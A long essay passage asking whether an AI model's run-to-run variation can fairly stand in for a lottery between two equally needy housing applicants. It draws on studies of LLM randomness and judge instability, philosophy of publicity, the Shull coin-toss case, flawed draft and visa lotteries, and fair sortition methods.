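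Some of the unevenness may come from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. With reasoning switched off, the assistant version of OLMo 3 7B had a 69% chance of answering with the digit 3. In the raw version, the chances of the ten digits ranged from about 6% to 14%.

The models did much better when the randomness came from outside and they only had to do arithmetic. For example, the researchers gave Qwen3-32B the random number 0.639 and a list of seven colours. The model divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, found that 0.639 fell in the fifth, and answered "purple", the fifth colour. All the Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) passed the test of evenness on digits this way. The bias returned when the researchers asked models to invent the starting number themselves.

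These experiments do not measure anyone's odds in a housing decision. The official asked for a judgement, so a model that leans towards Ana is not disobeying an instruction to be random. The lists of digits, colours and servers also had more options than the two names here. A model that writes out the case for each applicant might have more even odds than one that often answers "42".

But the results do undermine the assumption that odds will be roughly even whenever nothing favours either side. Nothing favoured any of the four servers, and the models had explicit instructions to treat them equally, yet there was one server they hardly ever inspected. Ana's and Ben's files contain many more details that could tilt the odds. A defender who says the odds were even anyway needs to support that claim with a measurement of the system in question.

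### Rerunning verdicts on closely matched options

Many of the available measurements come from models that judge other models' answers. Developers use such judges to compare systems because human judges are slow and expensive. Nobody has a claim in these comparisons, but the task has the same form as the council's, since the model reads two candidates and picks the better one.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) selected 29 pairs of good answers. Two judge models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1. They also scored each answer separately, and the average scores were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict. The highest figure was 56%, and it could exceed 50% because the judges could also declare a tie.

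A rate of 13.6% is too high for a steady judge but far too low for a fair lottery. If closely matched answers had even odds, nearly half of the verdicts would differ from the most common one. Yagubyan reports that both judges leaned significantly to one side on 24 of the 29 pairs, which means favoring that side at least 33 times out of 50. The better answer may have been winning on some pairs, since scores so near the top of the scale may hide real differences, but the average gap between the scores was not statistically significant for either judge.

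GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A, which the paper describes as the one shown first, in most of its verdicts on 21 of the 29 pairs (72%, p = 0.024). GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 (59%), which is well within chance. The 72% is weak evidence of a lean towards the first position because GPT-4o-mini also wrote all the A answers and, as Yagubyan acknowledges, may have preferred its own work. The paper also describes the order as random, so it is hard to tell what A's advantage measures. Separate counts for each order would have distinguished the effect of position from that of authorship.

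At temperature zero, the share of verdicts that differed from the most common one fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan recommends repeating the comparison and taking a majority vote. In these data, 11 runs were enough, on average, to match the majority of all 50 runs with 95% probability. Majority voting suits someone who wants a stable verdict, but it makes uneven odds more uneven. If Ana wins 60% of single runs, she wins 75% of majority votes over 11 runs, and with more runs her win becomes almost certain.

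Larger experiments show how much verdicts can change at temperature zero. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, took 500 questions from Arena-Hard, a test that compares AI models, and kept two models' answers to them fixed. GPT-4.1 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and Yorke combined the two verdicts into a win, a loss or a tie. When Yorke repeated the procedure with the same model version and instructions, 21.2% of the outcomes changed.

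Most of these changes were into or out of a tie. Only 2.0% of outcomes switched from one side winning to the other. The council's model has to name someone, so neither figure applies directly to it. Near-ties in one run could become reversals in a system that does not allow ties, but the experiment did not test this.

The changes were concentrated in close cases. When the two answers had come out exactly level in a separate run, 43.4% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% when one answer had come out much better. This gives some support to treating the variation as a fair lottery, since it was greatest where the judge had the weakest preference. However, Yorke points out that the experiment cannot distinguish questions that were really ambiguous from ones on which the judge was just unstable.

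The overall score moved by only about a point between runs. Of the 105 outcomes that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes mostly cancelled out. A council that checks only whether two groups of applicants receive equal numbers of homes could also miss many changed verdicts.

Rerunning each case once is also a rough test of a lottery, if a panel has already found the cases balanced. If Ana's chance is p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when the odds are even. If two runs on a set of balanced cases disagree only 10% of the time, most of those applicants did not have even odds. The odds might be about 95 to 5 in every case, or a fifth of the cases might be like coin tosses while the rest always come out the same way. The disagreement rate alone can't distinguish these explanations.

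### Rewording the files and the instructions

A different verdict after a change of wording may have nothing to do with the wording, since the model might have changed its verdict anyway. Yorke deals with this by taking the share of outcomes that differ between two sets of instructions and subtracting the average share that changes when each set is simply repeated. For example, 41.6% of outcomes changed when the judge had to give its verdict without any reasoning and under shorter instructions. On a plain repeat, 21.2% changed under the original instructions and 5.6% under the shorter ones:

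41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6) / 2 = 28.2 percentage points

Most of this effect came from a rise in ties. New criteria that put accuracy first had a smaller effect, 6.7 points, and left the overall score almost unchanged. Across all eight sets of instructions and 17 runs, only 26.4% of the questions kept the same outcome.

The figures also show that the judge's verdicts varied much less when it gave no reasoning. If the council asked for a name alone, almost all the variation might disappear, leaving little or no chance for the applicant whom the model did not favour.

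Moral verdicts also change with wording. van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote the everyday conflicts from their Reddit collection in several ways, keeping the central dispute the same, and compared the new verdicts with the old. They also changed the instructions while keeping the conflicts the same. When nothing was changed across three runs, an average of 8.3% of the conflicts received mixed verdicts.

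| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as adding a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| Added cues, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| A different viewpoint, such as telling the story in the third person | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the same instructions to the system message, which operators use for standing instructions | 22.5% |

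The small edits changed verdicts no more than a rerun did, so the models were not reacting to every stray detail. Changing the viewpoint clearly had an effect, but Van Nuenen and Sachdeva admit that it may alter how responsible a person seems, so some of the changes in verdicts may be reasonable. Moving the instructions to another part of the prompt adds nothing to the story, so that explanation doesn't apply to the changes that followed the move.

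In a larger sample, pairs of structured formats gave the same verdict 67.6% of the time. Across three alternative formats, one of which let the model reply freely, all the verdicts matched in only 35.7% of cases. Both figures understate how stable the models would be on ordinary cases, because the sample contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, including the rarer kinds that change most easily. The free replies were also hard to classify, and two human readers who sorted some of them into the five possible verdicts agreed only 66% of the time.

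Of the verdict changes caused by rewriting the conflicts, 58% moved the narrator from blamed to cleared or the reverse. In one conflict, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models returned the verdict that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he had behaved badly with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four returned the verdict that he was at fault.

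Rewriting changed 54.0% of the verdicts that found nobody at fault, the highest rate for any verdict, against 8.9% of those that blamed only the other person. Across formats, changes that cleared the narrator outnumbered changes that blamed the narrator by 4.3 to 1. The format seemed to act as what van Nuenen and Sachdeva call a "latent tie-breaker". The free-reply format probably accounts for much of this imbalance, since models rarely blame the person asking when they can answer freely. But a tie-breaker that usually favours one party doesn't give the sides equal chances, even if its individual results are unpredictable.

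Reasoning models had the problem too. Four of them, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall on the same sample. Newer models have since replaced them, so the rates may be different now. In Yagubyan's smaller experiment, two prompts with the same meaning produced different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 comparisons, which is another reason to include rewording in any test.

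### Who controls the odds

Stone argues that lotteries keep bad reasons out, but these findings make it hard to defend sampling noise that way. If a model's odds depend on the order of the files, the labels, the writing style and the form of the answer, anyone who controls one of these can influence who gets the place.

Suppose an official notices that the AI picks the applicant listed first in 80% of balanced cases, and starts listing her friends first. Over ten such cases, she can expect her friends to win eight places instead of five. Her prompts would look normal. The randomness would also help hide the favouritism, because a suspicious colleague who reran a prompt would sometimes see the other applicant win, as in a genuine lottery.

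Someone can also shift the odds with a passing remark. In their master's thesis, *Prompting Luck*, Bergqvist, Nørgaard and Nelander (2026) used the open model gpt-oss:20b in place of the random number generator in a simulated slot machine. In one mode of play, the number 10 averaged 1.7% of draws. When the prompt described 10 as a lucky number, its share rose to 15.9%. Mentioning that it was 10 o'clock had no such effect. The thesis shows that a prompt can raise one outcome's odds severalfold without telling the model to choose it. But it tested one small model on numbers, not verdicts, so we can't infer from it how much a similar remark would help Ana.

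Bias can arise without anyone intending it. If Ana's social worker describes her in the third person and Ben writes his own statement, their files differ in viewpoint, which had one of the largest effects in the Reddit experiment. Ben might add that he has done nothing to deserve his situation, and a model might treat this as a reason to doubt him, as one did with the man who defended himself over the tea. As with the fluent letters, the bias could then depend on who has help with an application.

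Removing the names, standardising the files and tossing a coin to decide the order would reduce these influences. But the council can't make the wording fair by random choice, as it can the order, because it has no complete list of wordings to draw from.

If a system passed the whole test, with narrow intervals around 50% in both orders and under every rewording tried, the operator could reasonably say that the odds were close to even for those files on that version of the model. The operator would have to test again whenever the provider changed the model. It would also need further evidence before applying the result to Ana and Ben, because odds that average close to even across other applicants may still be very uneven for individual pairs.

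Testing Ana's and Ben's own files would avoid that problem, but it would take 194 runs for each rewording, which is much more work than tossing a coin. The official would also learn which way the model leaned before she decided, and she would have hundreds of verdicts to choose from.

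## What the parties must be told

Suppose the council has done this testing, and the model's odds on Ana's and Ben's files are as close to even as anyone can measure, but neither applicant knows that chance will play a part. Whether the draw can still be fair to them depends on what makes a lottery fair.

### The case for an unannounced lottery

If a lottery is fair because of the chances it gives people, keeping it secret does not make it less fair. An official who tosses a good coin behind a closed door gives Ben a 50% chance, just as she would if he were watching. Similarly, an examiner who covers the names before marking essays treats the students impartially whether or not she tells them. On Broome's account, the chance itself partly satisfies Ben's claim, and he can have that chance without knowing it.

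Announcing a lottery can make it less fair. If applicants learn that the council draws lots between people with equal points, someone just below the leader has a reason to exaggerate to reach a tie. Two members of one household might apply separately to get two entries.

This is a good argument that a secret draw can give people equal chances. It leaves open whether the council owes Ben anything else, and he has several other complaints.

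### What Ben loses if nobody tells him

After a fair draw, the council can offer the loser a reason to accept the result, which is that he could easily have won. If the purpose is to reconcile Ben to the outcome, somebody has to tell him that reason. If the council only needs to be able to justify itself to him, it is enough that he could get the true reason by asking. But he has to know enough to ask, and he will not ask if he already has a letter that gives a different reason.

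Ben also loses the chance to object that the case was not balanced. Suppose a hospital report never reached his file. If he knows the council regards the two claims as tied, he can produce the report and break the tie. If he thinks an official weighed the claims and preferred Ana's, he will argue about the weighing instead. In the imaginary council described earlier, most mixed verdicts came from unbalanced cases, so an objection that the case was not balanced would usually have been correct.

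This argument requires actual disclosure, because nobody can challenge a finding they have not heard of. It also favours telling the applicants before the draw, when both have a reason to point out gaps in their files. Afterwards only the loser does, and the winner could lose a home if the council reopens the case.

Another complaint about secret draws comes from Wasserman's view that a draw is valuable because it expresses equal respect. An official who tosses a coin in secret may respect both applicants, but she could have respected them equally while picking one herself. On this view, drawing lots adds something only if Ana and Ben find out about it. It is not enough that they could find out, but a letter after the draw would be enough.

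### Principles that can govern openly

The political philosopher John Rawls argued that principles of justice must be public. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the principles that will govern their society, on the understanding that everyone will know them. This requirement, the publicity condition, rules out any principle that works only while people don't know that officials follow it. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, thought it could sometimes be right to do privately what it would be wrong to advocate in public.

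Immanuel Kant earlier proposed a test that secret policies can pass. To apply it, we imagine announcing the principle behind an action that affects other people's rights. If the announcement would defeat the principle, the action is unjust. Kant's test requires only that the principle could be disclosed, whereas Rawls's condition requires that people actually know the principles.

The council could meet even Rawls's condition by publishing a general policy on ties, without announcing each one, because the condition applies to the principles behind institutions. The best reason to also tell Ben that his own case is a tie is that he may want to dispute the finding.

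The council might adopt either of these policies:

- When two applicants tie, we draw lots.
- When two applicants tie, we send both files to an AI model, house the person it names, and tell the other that the winner's need was greater.

The council could publish a policy of drawing lots and carry on as before. Publishing the policy of using the model would defeat it, because nobody who had read it would believe the letters explaining the result by greater need. The letters make the policy fail both Kant's test and Rawls's. If the council dropped the promise to give that explanation, it could publish the rest, although applicants might ask why it did not use a coin.

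### The costs of openness

Openness about such decisions can also do harm. The American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt made this worry prominent in *Tragic Choices* (1978), which discusses how societies ration goods such as kidney dialysis. They distinguished deciding how much of a good to provide from deciding who gets it. When there is too little for everyone, any open method of choosing who gets it shows that the society is letting some people go without, which conflicts with values its members hold dear. Juries interested them partly because a jury gives no reasons, so the community never has to state the rule it used.

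An open draw for the flat would have this kind of drawback. Ben would learn that the council found his need as serious as Ana's and still had nothing for him. He might then ask who decided to fund only one place. If the council instead wrote that Ana's need was greater, it would hide the shortage by suggesting that he would have had a home if his situation had been a little worse. Some people in Ben's position might find that letter easier to bear.

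Calabresi and Bobbitt counted honesty among the values at stake and recognised that a society is harmed when it discovers a subterfuge. They did not conclude that officials should deceive people. Here the subterfuge is easy to discover, because anyone with both files and access to the model can send them again and may see it choose the other person. The worry supports discretion, such as declining to describe in detail how one person's suffering compares with another's. A jury that gives no reasons is discreet in this way, but the model's letter gives Ben a false reason.

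Privacy is another problem, because Ben would need to read Ana's medical records to challenge the finding fully. The council could instead show each applicant the findings about their own file, and have an independent reviewer read both files if either applicant objects.

### Two letters

Suppose the council turns the model's explanation into a letter for whoever loses. After the first run, it would write to Ben:

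> We carefully considered your lung condition and the damp in your flat. Another applicant has no home of her own, and we found her need more urgent.

If the official had used the second run, the council would have written to Ana:

> We carefully considered your lack of a settled home. Another applicant's health is getting worse where he lives, and we found his need more urgent.

Most of what the letters contain is true. Ben does have a lung condition, and Ana has no home of her own. The false parts are the comparison at the end of each letter and the implication that it decided who got the place. A coin toss doesn't create this problem because it comes with no reasons, whereas the model produces reasons that are presented as though they had decided the outcome.

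If the model writes its reasons before it names anyone, the passage about Ana's lack of a home may have led it to name her, since earlier tokens influence later ones. But random draws determined which reasons the model wrote, so the explanation can describe how one run arrived at Ana without explaining why she got the place instead of Ben. If the official asks for a name first and an explanation afterwards, the explanation does not contribute to the choice.

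The letter may also lead Ben to act on a mistake. He might pay for another doctor's report, or give up his flat because the council seems to care more about people with no home. An appeal might not help him, since the reviewer would find a sensible explanation. The expert review in the legal experiment showed that opposite verdicts can each come with a sound analysis, so even a careful reader of one explanation could not tell from it that another run would have gone the other way.

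The officials may not realise they have anything to disclose. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme believe that most lawyers, judges and law clerks who use products built on these models assume that the same question always gets the same answer, as with most computer programs. They offer no survey to support this, but an official who never sends a file twice would have little reason to suspect that the answer could change.

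After a real draw, the council could write a much shorter letter: "Your need and another applicant's were equal under our criteria. We had one place, so we drew lots, and the other applicant won." Ben might be angry about the shortage, but he would know his application had no weakness to correct.

### A coin toss in open court

Disclosure does not make every lottery legitimate. Keenan (2007), in *Judicial Inquiry and Review Commission of Virginia v. James Michael Shull*, gave the Virginia Supreme Court's account of the case of Judge James Shull, whom it removed from office. When two parents could not agree which of them should have the better part of a divided holiday period with their children, Shull told them he would toss a coin to decide, and tossed one twice in open court.

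Shull first argued that he had meant the toss to encourage the parents to settle the matter themselves, and to show them that his own award would be as random as the coin. He also pointed out that neither parent had objected. He later conceded that the toss was wrong.

The court agreed that it was, without asking whether the parents' claims were balanced. Keenan wrote that tossing a coin to decide a legal issue suggests that courts "subject litigants to games of chance in serious matters". She thought this could make the parents less willing to accept the result and reduce the public's confidence in judges, who must decide on the evidence and the law. A secret toss would not have met that standard either. The parents had come for a judgement, and they still lacked one after being told openly that they would not get it.

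The parents' failure to object does not justify the coin toss. People who depend on a judge for time with their children may be afraid to complain, so their silence does not show that they agreed. A basic condition for a lottery is also that the good cannot be divided. This case may not have met it, because parents who both want the better part of a holiday can often take turns from year to year.

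Shull's removal also rested on his conduct at a different custody hearing, so the case is not an example of a judge losing his post just for tossing a coin. At that hearing he twice made a woman lower her trousers in the courtroom so that he could inspect a wound on her thigh. She had no lawyer, and he knew that she had been in a mental hospital after injuring herself. During a recess he telephoned a hospital about the wound, so the parties had no part in his inquiry into a disputed fact. Keenan called this conduct "even more egregious" than the toss.

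The court also considered Shull's record. In 2004 the commission that oversees Virginia's judges had questioned him about insulting remarks to people in his courtroom, and had dismissed the complaints in the hope that he would learn. He was only the second judge the court had removed since the commission was created in 1971.

We therefore cannot tell whether the court would have removed him for the toss alone. But once the court found misconduct, the state constitution allowed it only to censure or remove him, and the toss was one of the three violations it found. Presumably the toss by itself would have led to at least a censure.

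The case raises the question of whether Ana and Ben's council has authority to draw lots. If the council's rules promise every applicant a decision on the merits by an official, telling applicants about a lottery would only warn them that the council was about to break those rules. It would first have to change the rules to allow lotteries between tied applicants.

### How much already depends on chance

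Shull's claim that his award would have been as random as a coin toss was not absurd. In *Solomonic Judgements* (1989), Jon Elster argued that when both parents are fit, courts often cannot tell which would be better for the child, and that a long fight over the question can itself hurt the child. He treated tossing a coin as a serious alternative, and thought people resist it partly because they would rather go through the motions of reasoning than admit that reason cannot settle the matter. Neil Duxbury's *Random Justice* (1999), a book on lotteries in legal decisions, also argued that lawyers dismiss chance too quickly, and linked their resistance to the expectation that a legal decision should come with reasons.

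Elster and Duxbury give some support to openly adopting a lottery, but not to presenting a chance outcome as a judgement. Elster's diagnosis even counts against the model's letters, which let a council appear to reason with almost no effort.

A defender can find more support in the luck that remains in ordinary courts. Waldron (2008), in *Lucky in Your Judge*, examined how far a verdict depends on which judge happens to hear the case. Some of his examples involve plain misconduct, such as that of a town justice in New York State who said he followed his own common sense "and the hell with the law", but luck remains even when every judge reasons carefully.

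Suppose one judge sentences a forger to 15 years and would have given an armed robber 30. Another judge sentences an armed robber to 10 years and would have given a forger 5. Both judges have thought hard about how sentences for different crimes should compare, and both consider robbery the more serious crime, but the forger gets five years more than the robber.

Waldron thinks a person who loses in this way cannot fairly call the decision arbitrary, since the judge considered the proper questions and had reasons for her answer. The loser can still complain of unfairness, because someone with exactly the same case did better before a different judge. Waldron takes this complaint seriously but doubts that courts can do much about it. His reply to the unlucky litigant is, "Yes, you were unlucky, I suppose. But what is one to do?" A rule could, for example, limit punitive damages, which punish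 a defendant, to ten times the compensation for the loss. Every judge would apply that rule the same way, but it might be unbearably crude, and judges would interpret any subtler rule differently.

A defender may argue that if litigants have to accept bad luck in their judge, Ben should accept bad luck in his run of the model. One difference is that a judge whose view of the law favours Ana would probably decide for her again tomorrow, while the model might name Ben if it were run again a minute later. Waldron mentions a closer human parallel, a judge whose understanding of what justice requires changes between Monday and Tuesday. But that judge has changed her mind and can defend her new view against the old one, whereas nobody reconsidered anything between the official's two runs.

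The council also has a good answer to Waldron's question about what to do. Although courts cannot get rid of this luck without giving up much of what makes individual judgement valuable, the council can stop sampling noise from deciding between tied applicants without that loss, because no reasons remain for preferring one applicant to another.

Waldron argues that equal odds alone would not make a judicial lottery fair, because the law should treat like cases alike and a lottery would give them different results. This objection applies to a model that decides separately whether each of two similar people qualifies for a benefit, because the model could give both the same answer. The objection is much weaker against a draw between Ana and Ben. They cannot both have the flat, so equal chances may be the closest the council can come to treating them alike.

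### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

An official who wants to tell applicants how far a model's verdicts vary might look to its developer for an answer. *Claude’s Constitution* sets out how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave. Anthropic prefers cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules, and accepts some loss of predictability and transparency as a result. That trade-off concerns how a model adapts to new situations. Neither the discussion of it nor the section on honesty addresses opposite verdicts on an identical file.

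Anthropic says it wants Claude to avoid expressing more confidence than it has. If the files are level, a confident letter in favour of either applicant falls short of that aim. Anthropic also objects to deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy, so a model should not declare a tie just to escape a hard comparison.

Another aim is for the reasoning a user sees to reflect the reasoning that drives the model's behaviour. This would help the official understand a single run, but a model could fully achieve it and still produce both letters. Each explanation would accurately show how its run reached a name, and the official would learn about the disagreement only by asking twice.

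Anthropic also likens Claude's responses to policies, because so many people use Claude. It suggests imagining 1,000 users sending the same message and finding the best way to respond to all of them. The exercise is mainly meant for requests that some users might misuse, but it is useful here too. If 1,000 officials sent in Ana's and Ben's files, it is hard to see why the best policy would be to give 620 a confident case for Ana and 380 a confident case for Ben. Telling all of them that the files do not favor either applicant would be more accurate.

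OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Guo and Wolfe's summary of the Spec in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) includes conflicting instructions, risky situations, and default behaviour on honesty and factual accuracy. It does not mention whether identical questions should get identical verdicts, but it is not a complete list.

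Both companies present these documents as aims. Guo and Wolfe call the Model Spec a "north star" and introduce a set of tests to measure how well models follow it. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. A council therefore can't use either document as evidence of what its own system will do, let alone of Ben's odds, and has to rely on its own measurements.

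### A notice to the parties

The council should send its notice before the draw, while both applicants can still correct their files. It should give them the same information at the same time, because knowing a decision-maker's habits can be an advantage. Waldron quotes a Chicago prosecutor's account of going through a list of 28 judges with a defence lawyer, who had a reason to avoid one judge after another. Similarly, an adviser who had run the council's model many times might know which kind of file it tended to favour.

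The notice should also explain what an applicant can challenge. The US Supreme Court has held, in a ruling Waldron quotes, that a defendant has no entitlement to "the luck of a lawless decisionmaker". Similarly, Ben should not get a new draw just because it might go his way. He should be able to object that the claims were not balanced, or that the council did not follow the procedure it announced.

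The notice below would suit either a conventional draw or a model the council had deliberately adopted to draw lots. A council is not ready to send it until it can fill in the odds and name the rule that allows it to use chance.

> We have one place in supported housing, and you and one other applicant have equal claims to it under our published criteria. [Number] reviewers read both applications separately and reached this conclusion. Their findings about your application are enclosed. If you think the findings are wrong, or that something is missing from your file, you can tell us by [date]. An independent reviewer will then read both files, and we will not choose between you until we have replied. If the claims are still equal, we will let chance decide, as [rule] allows, on [date and time] by [method]. You will each have a [number]% chance of getting the place. We know this because [evidence].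 [If we use an AI model: The model may write reasons for the name it gives. We will ignore them, because we have already found that the reasons do not favour either of you.] We will make one draw and accept its result. You can ask [name], who does not work for us, to check that we did. You can appeal if we did not follow this notice. If you lose the draw, it will not mean that the other person needed a home more than you did, and it will not count against you if you apply again.

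## How to check that there was one honest draw

The notice contains promises that neither applicant can verify alone. Ben would get the same letter saying he lost a fair draw whether or not there was one. Someone outside the council therefore has to confirm that the official used the odds in the notice and drew only once, and that the council accepted the result. Both the odds and the procedure need checking, because the official could have tossed a fair coin until Ana won or tossed a two-headed coin once.

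Governments have held lotteries with much more at stake, under published rules and in front of cameras, and still got the odds wrong.

### Capsules in a bowl

On 1 December 1969, during the Vietnam War, the Selective Service System, the US conscription agency, held a televised lottery to decide the order in which it would call men to serve in 1970. The lottery covered men born from 1944 to 1950 (Selective Service System, *Vietnam Lotteries*). Before then, local boards had wide discretion over whom to draft, and they drafted poor men and Black men at higher rates (Johnson, Dawes and Conley, 2019, *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?*). President Nixon wanted a lottery to remove such biases.

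Each of 366 capsules held one date. The first date drawn was 14 September, so men with that birthday got number 1 and would be called first. The draft agency called men in order of number until it had enough, so a high number could keep someone out of the army.

The trouble began the weekend before, when two officers prepared the capsules. Fienberg (1971), in *Randomization and Social Affairs*, quotes a newspaper account that the man in charge confirmed as basically correct. The officers put the January capsules in a wooden box and pushed them to one side with a cardboard divider. They poured the February capsules into the empty side, counted them, and pushed them in with the January ones. They did the same for each later month, so the January capsules were mixed eleven times and the December capsules once. One officer then shook the box several times and carried it up three flights of stairs.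 On the day of the draw, the capsules went from the box into a deep bowl, where nobody stirred them, and people mostly drew from the top.

In a random draw, the average number for each month should be close to 183.5, the midpoint between 1 and 366. Johnson and colleagues reproduce the averages from Fienberg's analysis:

| Month | Average number | Month | Average number |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 201.2 | July | 181.5 |
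| February | 203.0 | August | 173.5 |
| March | 225.8 | September | 157.3 |
| April | 203.7 | October | 182.5 |
| May | 208.0 | November | 148.7 |
| June | 195.7 | December | 121.5 |

Every month in the first half of the year is above the midpoint, and every month in the second half is below it. Men with late birthdays therefore tended to get lower numbers and earlier calls. Two weeks after the draw, The Harvard Crimson (1969) quoted an estimate that such a pattern had about a 1 in 500 chance. A simple count gives a similar answer. There are 924 ways to choose which six months come out above the midpoint, and only two of them (1 in 462) split the year into its first and second halves.

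That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because people noticed the pattern before they calculated how unlikely it was. In *Nonrandom Risk*, Starr (1997) gives a test that uses the individual dates. Of the 183 dates in the second half of the year, 109 got a number in the lower half, compared with 74 of the 183 in the first half. A fair draw would produce a gap that wide less than once in 2,000 times.

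The bias was real, but chance had a much larger effect on the numbers. Starr puts the correlation between a date's place in the year and its number at −0.226, so the time of year accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the numbers. Television viewers could not have seen a bias of that size as the capsules came out, and they hadn't seen the mixing. A magazine editor had watched the officers prepare the box, but he could confirm only that they had not cheated, not that pushing capsules around with a divider mixes them properly.

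Before the 1969 draft lottery, the agency had reason to know that mixing capsules by hand might not work. For the draft lottery of 1940, officials had emptied 9,000 numbered capsules into a bowl in lots of about a hundred and stirred them with a small wooden paddle. No number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. Fienberg cites a calculation that chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in about 10^41 lotteries. The agency's director admitted to the President that the stirring had not mixed the numbers completely. Fienberg complains that the officials of 1969 did not learn from this.

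### How the draft lottery changed

The statistician John Tukey addressed the problem in testimony he prepared for a Senate hearing that apparently never took place. He wrote that randomness lies in what we know about the process and the relative probabilities of its outcomes, not "in the appearance of a single result". Just as one toss cannot show whether a coin is fair, one odd-looking order of birthdays does not prove that the mixing failed.

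Tukey therefore recommended procedures that can survive a faulty part. If two people distrust each other's coins, each can toss one, and the result can depend on whether the coins match. Suppose that one coin lands heads with probability p, and that the other is fair. The chance of a match is then:

p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½ = ½

This holds even if p is 1, as with a two-headed penny. But the tosses must be independent, so the owner of the trick coin must not be able to see how the fair coin lands before choosing how to play.

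The agency's next lottery, in July 1970, used some of these ideas. Each draw paired a capsule from a rotating cylinder of dates with one from a rotating cylinder of numbers. The National Bureau of Standards supplied random orders for loading both cylinders. Officials had also tested beforehand how long mixing took, using black and white capsules. One cylinder broke down and turned for only half an hour instead of an hour, according to notes from Appalachian State University. However, because the loading order was random, much less depended on the turning. When Starr applied the half-year test to this draw, the gap had almost disappeared. Low numbers went to 94 of the 182 earlier dates and 88 of the 183 later ones, which a fair draw could easily produce.

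The improvement did not help men whom the first lottery had already placed near the front. By 4 January 1970, a federal judge in Wisconsin had agreed to hear a test case (Rosenbaum, 1970). In *United States v. Kotrlik* (1972), two men told the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the officers had not mixed the capsules enough. The trial court had refused to appoint experts to criticise the procedure, reasoning that the drawing had no plan, purpose or pattern and so was random in the ordinary sense of the word. The appeals judges agreed, and endorsed the trial court's remark that officials had not deliberately selected the number for the defendant's birthday. In *United States v. Battin*, the Ninth Circuit also upheld a trial court's refusal to hear expert evidence that men had unequal chances.

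The judges in effect asked whether anyone had singled out these men, which is close to Stone's test of whether a lottery keeps bad reasons out. The 1969 draw does well on that test. It does badly on equal chances, but the experts who could have explained this never got to testify. A council whose model had unequal odds might likewise argue that no official chose Ben to lose, but it could not truthfully tell him that he had a 50% chance.

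### The visa lottery that the State Department voided

Each year the United States runs a lottery whose winners may apply for green cards. For the 2012 programme, over 19 million people entered during a thirty-day period in late 2010. The results came out in early May 2011, and more than 90% of the winners had entered in the first two days, according to the district court in *Smirnov v. Clinton*. If entries had arrived evenly, a fair draw would have picked about 7% of the winners from those two days.

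The State Department's *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011) blamed a computer error and declared the results invalid because the selection had not been fair and random, as the law required. The Department cancelled all notices of winning and announced a new draw from the original entries. IEEE Spectrum's *US State Department Diversity Lottery Fiasco Root Causes Explained* reports that about 22,000 people were disappointed.

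Some winners of the first draw sued to keep their places. The district court dismissed the case on 14 July 2011. The Department announced the results of the second draw the next day, and most of the plaintiffs had not won again. In *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, called the mistake a "regrettable error" but upheld the dismissal. The court explained that a regulation required the Department to rank the entries at random, and that the new program used to randomise the first draw had not done so.

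Nobody had set out to favour people who entered early, so the lottery might have counted as random in the ordinary sense that satisfied the Ninth Circuit. The two rulings are easier to reconcile if we notice that both courts let the agency's decision stand. Selective Service stood by its results, and the State Department cancelled its own. The rulings therefore give Ben little idea of when he could force a council to draw again.

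The visa lottery also shows why the check should come before anyone hears that they have won. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* notes that cancelling the results caused a lot of stress to people who had first received good news. The Department could have counted winners by date of entry before it published anything, and would have found the problem in minutes.

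A council allocating one flat cannot make such a count, because its draw has only one winner. A few dozen winners are enough to raise suspicion when more than nine in ten come from two days of entries, but a bias like the one in the draft lottery takes hundreds of results to detect. The council's auditor has to examine the process or pool many cases.

### Drawing a citizens' panel

Organisers of citizens' panels have found a way to make the odds of selection visible. These panels bring together members of the public to discuss a policy question, and organisers choose the members by lot (sortition). They usually invite a large random sample of the population and select the panel from those who volunteer. The volunteers rarely represent the public well, so the organisers set quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and education.

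Quotas can make equal chances impossible. Suppose that 80 women and 20 men volunteer for a panel that needs ten of each. Each woman then has a 12.5% chance of being chosen (10 in 80), and each man has a 50% chance (10 in 20). These chances are easy to calculate with one quota, but when several quotas overlap, the number of possible panels becomes enormous. Someone with a common combination of characteristics may then have a much smaller chance than anybody intended.

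Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, treat this as an optimisation problem. Their main algorithm assigns probabilities to whole panels, using only panels that meet every quota. A volunteer's chance of selection is the sum of the probabilities of all the panels that include them. The algorithm first makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then raises the next lowest without reducing the first, and so on. On data from ten real assemblies, the resulting chances were considerably closer to equal than those from the previous standard method.

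Volunteers still had to trust a computer to draw the panel with the probabilities it had calculated. In *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, also from 2021, Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia replace that step with a public draw. The software converts the probabilities into a list of, say, 1,000 panels, each equally likely to be drawn, and repeats a panel on the list if it should have a higher chance. The organisers number the panels from 000 to 999 and draw three digits with lottery balls. A volunteer who is on 125 of the panels can count them and see that her chance is 12.5%.

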